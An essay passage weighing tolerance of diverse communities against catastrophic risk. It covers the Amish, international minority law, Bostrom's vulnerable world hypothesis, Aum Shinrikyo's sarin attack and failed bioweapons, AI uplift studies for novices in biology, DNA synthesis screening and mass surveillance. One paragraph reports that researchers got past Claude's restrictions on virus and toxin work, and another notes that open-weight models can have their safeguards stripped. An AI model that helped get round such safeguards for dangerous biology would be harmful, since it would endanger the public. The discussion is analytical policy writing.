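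It is wrong to treat people merely as a means, but not every use of people as a means is wrong. A shopkeeper is a means of getting bread, but buying it doesn't wrong her, because she has her own reasons for selling. Similarly, outsiders don't wrong the Amish by being glad they exist, or by respecting a freedom the Amish want anyway. Outsiders do wrong people if they keep them in a community they would otherwise leave, or ignore abuse there because intervening might weaken the community.

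One way to check a policy is to imagine that outsiders would never learn anything from the community. An exemption from military service would still make sense, because its purpose is to respect members' consciences. So would a subsidy for the farming village's school, if the villagers want it and what their children learn there would also be useful elsewhere. But a rule that kept village children ignorant of city life would lose its main justification.

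A hedger also has less need to keep members against their will than it might seem. If real exit rights lowered Amish retention from 85% to 50%, each couple would still add 2.5 members to the next generation. The values would survive, and the people who held them would have had a better chance to choose them. In small communities with few children, the right to leave conflicts with preserving the community. If everyone in such a community wants to leave, the hedger should let it end and keep the best possible record of it.

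### Protection in law

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, bars states from denying members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture together. Because individuals hold this right, it can protect them against exclusion from their community as well as against assimilation. Under Canadian law, Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lost her Indian status and her right to live on her reserve when she married a non-Indian, though a man would have kept both. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Article 27, and Canada changed the law four years later.

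The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) goes further by recognising indigenous peoples' rights to self-determination, to control schools that teach in their own languages, and to be free from forced assimilation. Under the declaration, states should seek a people's free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that affect it. The declaration also guarantees its rights equally to men and women. But it isn't a binding treaty, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it before changing their positions. It also doesn't usually cover the Amish or the Haredim, because they aren't indigenous peoples.

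UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions binds the more than 150 states that have joined it. It mainly affirms their right to support their own films, books, music and broadcasting. A government can use it to defend a subsidy for films in a small language, but it gives a dissenting community no claim against that government. Nobody may invoke it to infringe human rights. The United States, where most Amish people live, has not joined.

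American religious exemptions have also become less secure since *Yoder*. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't generally exempt believers from neutral laws that apply to everyone. It didn't overrule *Yoder*, but treated it as a special case involving parents' rights. Congress restored some protection by statute in 1993, but the Court later ruled that Congress couldn't impose the statute on the states, which run most schools.

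These laws mostly restrain governments. They would help if a state closed Amish schools or banned Yiddish, but they do little about roads, wages or a chatbot that people can call from a flip phone. A community can ask its government to block the chatbot's number, as the rabbinical committee in Israel already does for kosher phones. If the government agreed, it would protect the community from outside influence but also make it harder for someone like Malki to learn how to leave.

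## Whether tolerating many value systems enables catastrophic factions

A society that tolerates communities harmless to outsiders, such as the pacifist Amish or a religious movement whose rabbi bans chatbots, usually also gives privacy and freedom of association to groups that would like to kill everyone else. This danger was limited while such groups had only guns and bombs, but new technology, including AI, might let one of them destroy all the other value systems at once.

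### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

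The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
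- People and states have diverse motivations. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

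Diverse motivations matter most when a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use for the apocalyptic residual to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom also describes dangers that don't depend on unusual values. Two superpowers might each gain by striking first, billions of people might each pollute a little for profit, or scientists might destroy the planet by accident. A world that agreed about morality could still suffer any of these. The security case against tolerating many value systems therefore rests mainly on small groups that acquire the means of mass destruction.

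### What making people more alike would achieve

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe, but favours delaying the most dangerous inventions and speeding up those that protect against them.

Changing motives is the response that most directly opposes moral diversity, and Bostrom expects little from it. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That range spans about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2). If the number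 required is equally likely to lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving the residual makes a difference about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of the time.

On this reasoning, a government that eliminated half the world's violent sects would gain fairly little safety. Bostrom puts more weight on policing and global governance. States would watch people closely enough to intercept anyone preparing mass destruction, and a global authority would make every state do so, since a single lax country could shelter the attackers.

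### What Aum Shinrikyo could and couldn't do

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). The sect's founder, Shoko Asahara, combined Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas and predicted a world war that his followers would survive. He also taught that killing people could benefit their souls. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and several members with scientific training.

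Aum also tried to make biological weapons, but failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes the programme as the most extensive of its kind discovered outside a government, and concludes that repeated failures didn't deter the sect. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) drew on long interviews with members, some of them on death row, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum had the will, money and time but lacked practical skill, some of which AI might now supply.

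Aum is weaker evidence that Japan tolerated too many beliefs. In 1989 its members murdered a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son, and in 1994 they killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto. The police were wary of seeming to persecute a religion, and raided the sect's main compound only after the Tokyo attack. They could have pursued the murderers without judging anyone's theology. In 1997 a Japanese commission refused to dissolve Aum under a law against subversive groups because it found too little evidence of continuing danger. Parliament later put the sect under official observation.

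### How small chances add up

Suppose that 1,000 factions would cause a catastrophe if they could, and that each independently has a chance p of succeeding in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years is

1 − (1 − p)^(1,000 × 100)

If p is 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%. If p is 1 in 10 million, it comes to 1%.

History is little help in choosing between these figures. If 1,000 such factions had existed for the past 50 years, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there would still have been a 61% chance of no catastrophe. The past is also a poor guide if AI is making the factions more capable.

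The portfolio argument shows how much of this risk might be worth taking. In the earlier model of 20 equally likely value systems, a varied world has an expected value of 16.8% of the best possible future if a minority with the right values persuades everyone 20% of the time. A uniform world has an expected value of 5%. If variety adds a chance r of losing everything, the two worlds are equally good when

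(1 − r) × 16.8% = 5%

This makes r about 70%. If minorities who are right persuade everyone only 1% of the time, the varied world is worth about 5.6% before subtracting the risk, and variety is worth having only if the added risk is below about 11%.

At an added risk of 63%, the varied world is therefore slightly better than the uniform one if persuasion works 20% of the time (6.2% against 5%), and much worse if it works 1% of the time (2.1% against 5%). At an added risk of 1%, it is better in both cases. Someone with a clear favourite should accept less added risk. In the earlier example, where the favourite had a 24% chance of being right and 81% of the resources, the varied world was worth about 29%, against 24% for a uniform world run by the favourite, so this person should accept an added risk of at most about 18%.

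Even a low annual risk becomes serious over a long enough period. If each of the 1,000 factions has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so within 10,000 years. Over a long reflection of a million years, a catastrophe would be practically certain. Humanity could sustain a diverse world for that long only by making attacks steadily harder.

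### What the calculation leaves out

The thresholds apply only to the risk that variety adds, because a uniform world would have dangerous people too. If imposing one value system removed only half of the 1,000 factions, the uniform world would still have a 39% chance of catastrophe at the higher rate. Tolerating the other 500 would add a 39% chance of catastrophe in cases where the uniform world would have avoided one, well below the 70% threshold.

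The calculation also assumes that more value systems mean more dangerous factions. But the Amish add a value system without adding any danger, and attackers may come from the mainstream. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Judging whether toleration is dangerous requires an estimate of how many attackers a more uniform society would prevent. Persecution might also create attackers by convincing peaceful dissenters that they have nothing to lose.

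Factions' chances aren't independent either, because an invention that helps one may help all. If the two yearly rates seem equally likely, the estimated risk over a century is about 32%, halfway between 63% and 1%. That average doesn't show that the world may be either fairly safe or in great danger.

Finally, the model counts every catastrophe as the loss of all future value. An event that killed 15% of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but the survivors could still build a good future. The model also can't represent outcomes worse than an empty world, such as a faction taking over the world and filling it with suffering.

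### Whether AI helps small groups

The best experiment so far on AI and laboratory skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

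The AI group got further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the experiment, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but a real group would.

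The models were from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice explained some of the failures. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that lack of laboratory experience, which stopped Aum, is a weak safeguard in any case.

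AI may help trained people more than novices. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who says that AI amplifies existing expertise. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Aum had money and scientists, so it was more like those attackers than like the students in Hong and colleagues' trial, and the trial's reassuring result may not apply to a similar group today.

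Digi24 also reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in September in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got round its restrictions. Their intentions are hard to judge because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI system has started a biological weapons project by itself.

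A company can make the models it runs refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Neither figure measures skill in biology, but if the gap there is similar, refusals by the leading companies will delay a determined group by less than a year.

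### Limiting capabilities instead of beliefs

Governments can make attacks harder without asking what anyone believes. In the faction model, cutting each faction's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million reduces the risk over a century from 63% to 1%. To get the same result by suppressing factions, a government would have to eliminate 990 of the 1,000.

Synthetic DNA screening is an example. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must check who their customers are and screen orders for dangerous sequences, neither of which requires knowing a customer's religion. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

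The policy doesn't cover researchers without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. That would extend screening abroad without the global authority Bostrom has in mind, though a supplier that didn't want American business could ignore the standards.

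No single safeguard is enough. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND recommends combining limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, but warns that targeted measures protect only against some technologies, and perhaps only for a time. Background checks could become a test of belief if officials treated an unusual faith as a warning sign, so someone who wants to preserve diversity as a hedge would want them to look for violence and threats instead.

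### Catastrophes under a single doctrine

Suppressing factions doesn't make a society safe from its own rulers. During China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's government forced farmers into communes and took grain based on greatly exaggerated harvest reports. Tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961. Officials had learned that honesty was dangerous, and when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. Sects can also kill on this scale. A heterodox Christian sect began the Taiping Rebellion in China in 1850, and an estimated 20–30 million people died, though this required an army and fourteen years of civil war.

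If a uniform regime has a 20% chance of causing its own catastrophe, its expected value in the portfolio model falls from 5% to 4%, and the added risk worth accepting for variety rises from 70% to 76%. The change is small because most of the uniform world's loss comes from the 95% chance that its values are wrong. Bostrom also warns that a world government captured by a bad enough ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

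But a world of many independent states can also cause a catastrophe through war. The United States and the Soviet Union once had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them. Communities with different values can live under shared institutions that prevent war, so the risk of war is a better argument for limiting the independence of armies than for limiting the variety of values.

### Variety in defence and recovery

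Communities that live differently may not all fail together. When influenza spread across the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and nobody there died of it. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people after its New Zealand administration let an infected ship land. The islanders had much the same culture, so the difference came from having two governments. If one administrator had made the wrong decision for both, there would have been no example of what quarantine could do.

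Different ways of life can also help a society withstand disruption. Amish farmers could keep ploughing during a long power cut and teach their neighbours how, though they would still suffer without the hospitals and customers they depend on. Similarly, separate AI ecosystems might prevent one hidden flaw from disabling every system that runs a hospital or a power station, provided that their developers hadn't all trained them the same way.

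Variety is a disadvantage when everyone has to take the same precaution. If one laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, the country with the weakest rules would set the level of safety for all the others. Someone hedging against value error therefore has reason to want common minimum rules for the most dangerous work and local choice about most other things.

### When surveillance would end variety

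Inspectors can monitor a dangerous technology if it needs rare materials or machines. In Bostrom's imagined history, the ingredients are glass, metal and batteries, so inspectors would have to monitor people instead. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

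He chose the Orwellian name deliberately and doesn't recommend the system overall. It could let a dominant ideology control every part of life, and people who knew everything was recorded might become cautious and conventional. Under such a system, a woman like Malki could not have secretly asked a chatbot how to leave her community.

Surveillance of this kind would end variety if it had to cover everyone. The Amish could not refuse the tag, because any community that could refuse would be the obvious place to prepare an attack. Most dissenting communities depend on exemptions, and a system that can't grant any would leave them only the differences the authorities chose to allow.

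False alarms would also affect dissenters most. Suppose 60 people in a country of 60 million are planning mass murder. A system that flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else will flag about 60,000 innocent people, or about a thousand for every plotter. Software that learns what is suspicious from how most people behave would probably flag people with unusual ways of life more often. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

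Diverse value systems could survive under more limited surveillance. Bostrom says his argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates, and officials see only the information they need. If dissenting communities chose some of those bodies, a majority would find it harder to turn the system against them. This protection would fail if one government could later replace the bodies or add peaceful dissent to the list of forbidden acts.

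On the portfolio numbers, surveillance that ended variety would be worthwhile only if nothing narrower would work and it removed more risk than the earlier thresholds, 11% or 70% depending on how well good values spread. As long as dangerous work still requires specialised equipment, materials and skill, governments can control those first. Bostrom replies that they may not get enough warning to wait, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would create a "turnkey totalitarianism" for whoever controlled it next.
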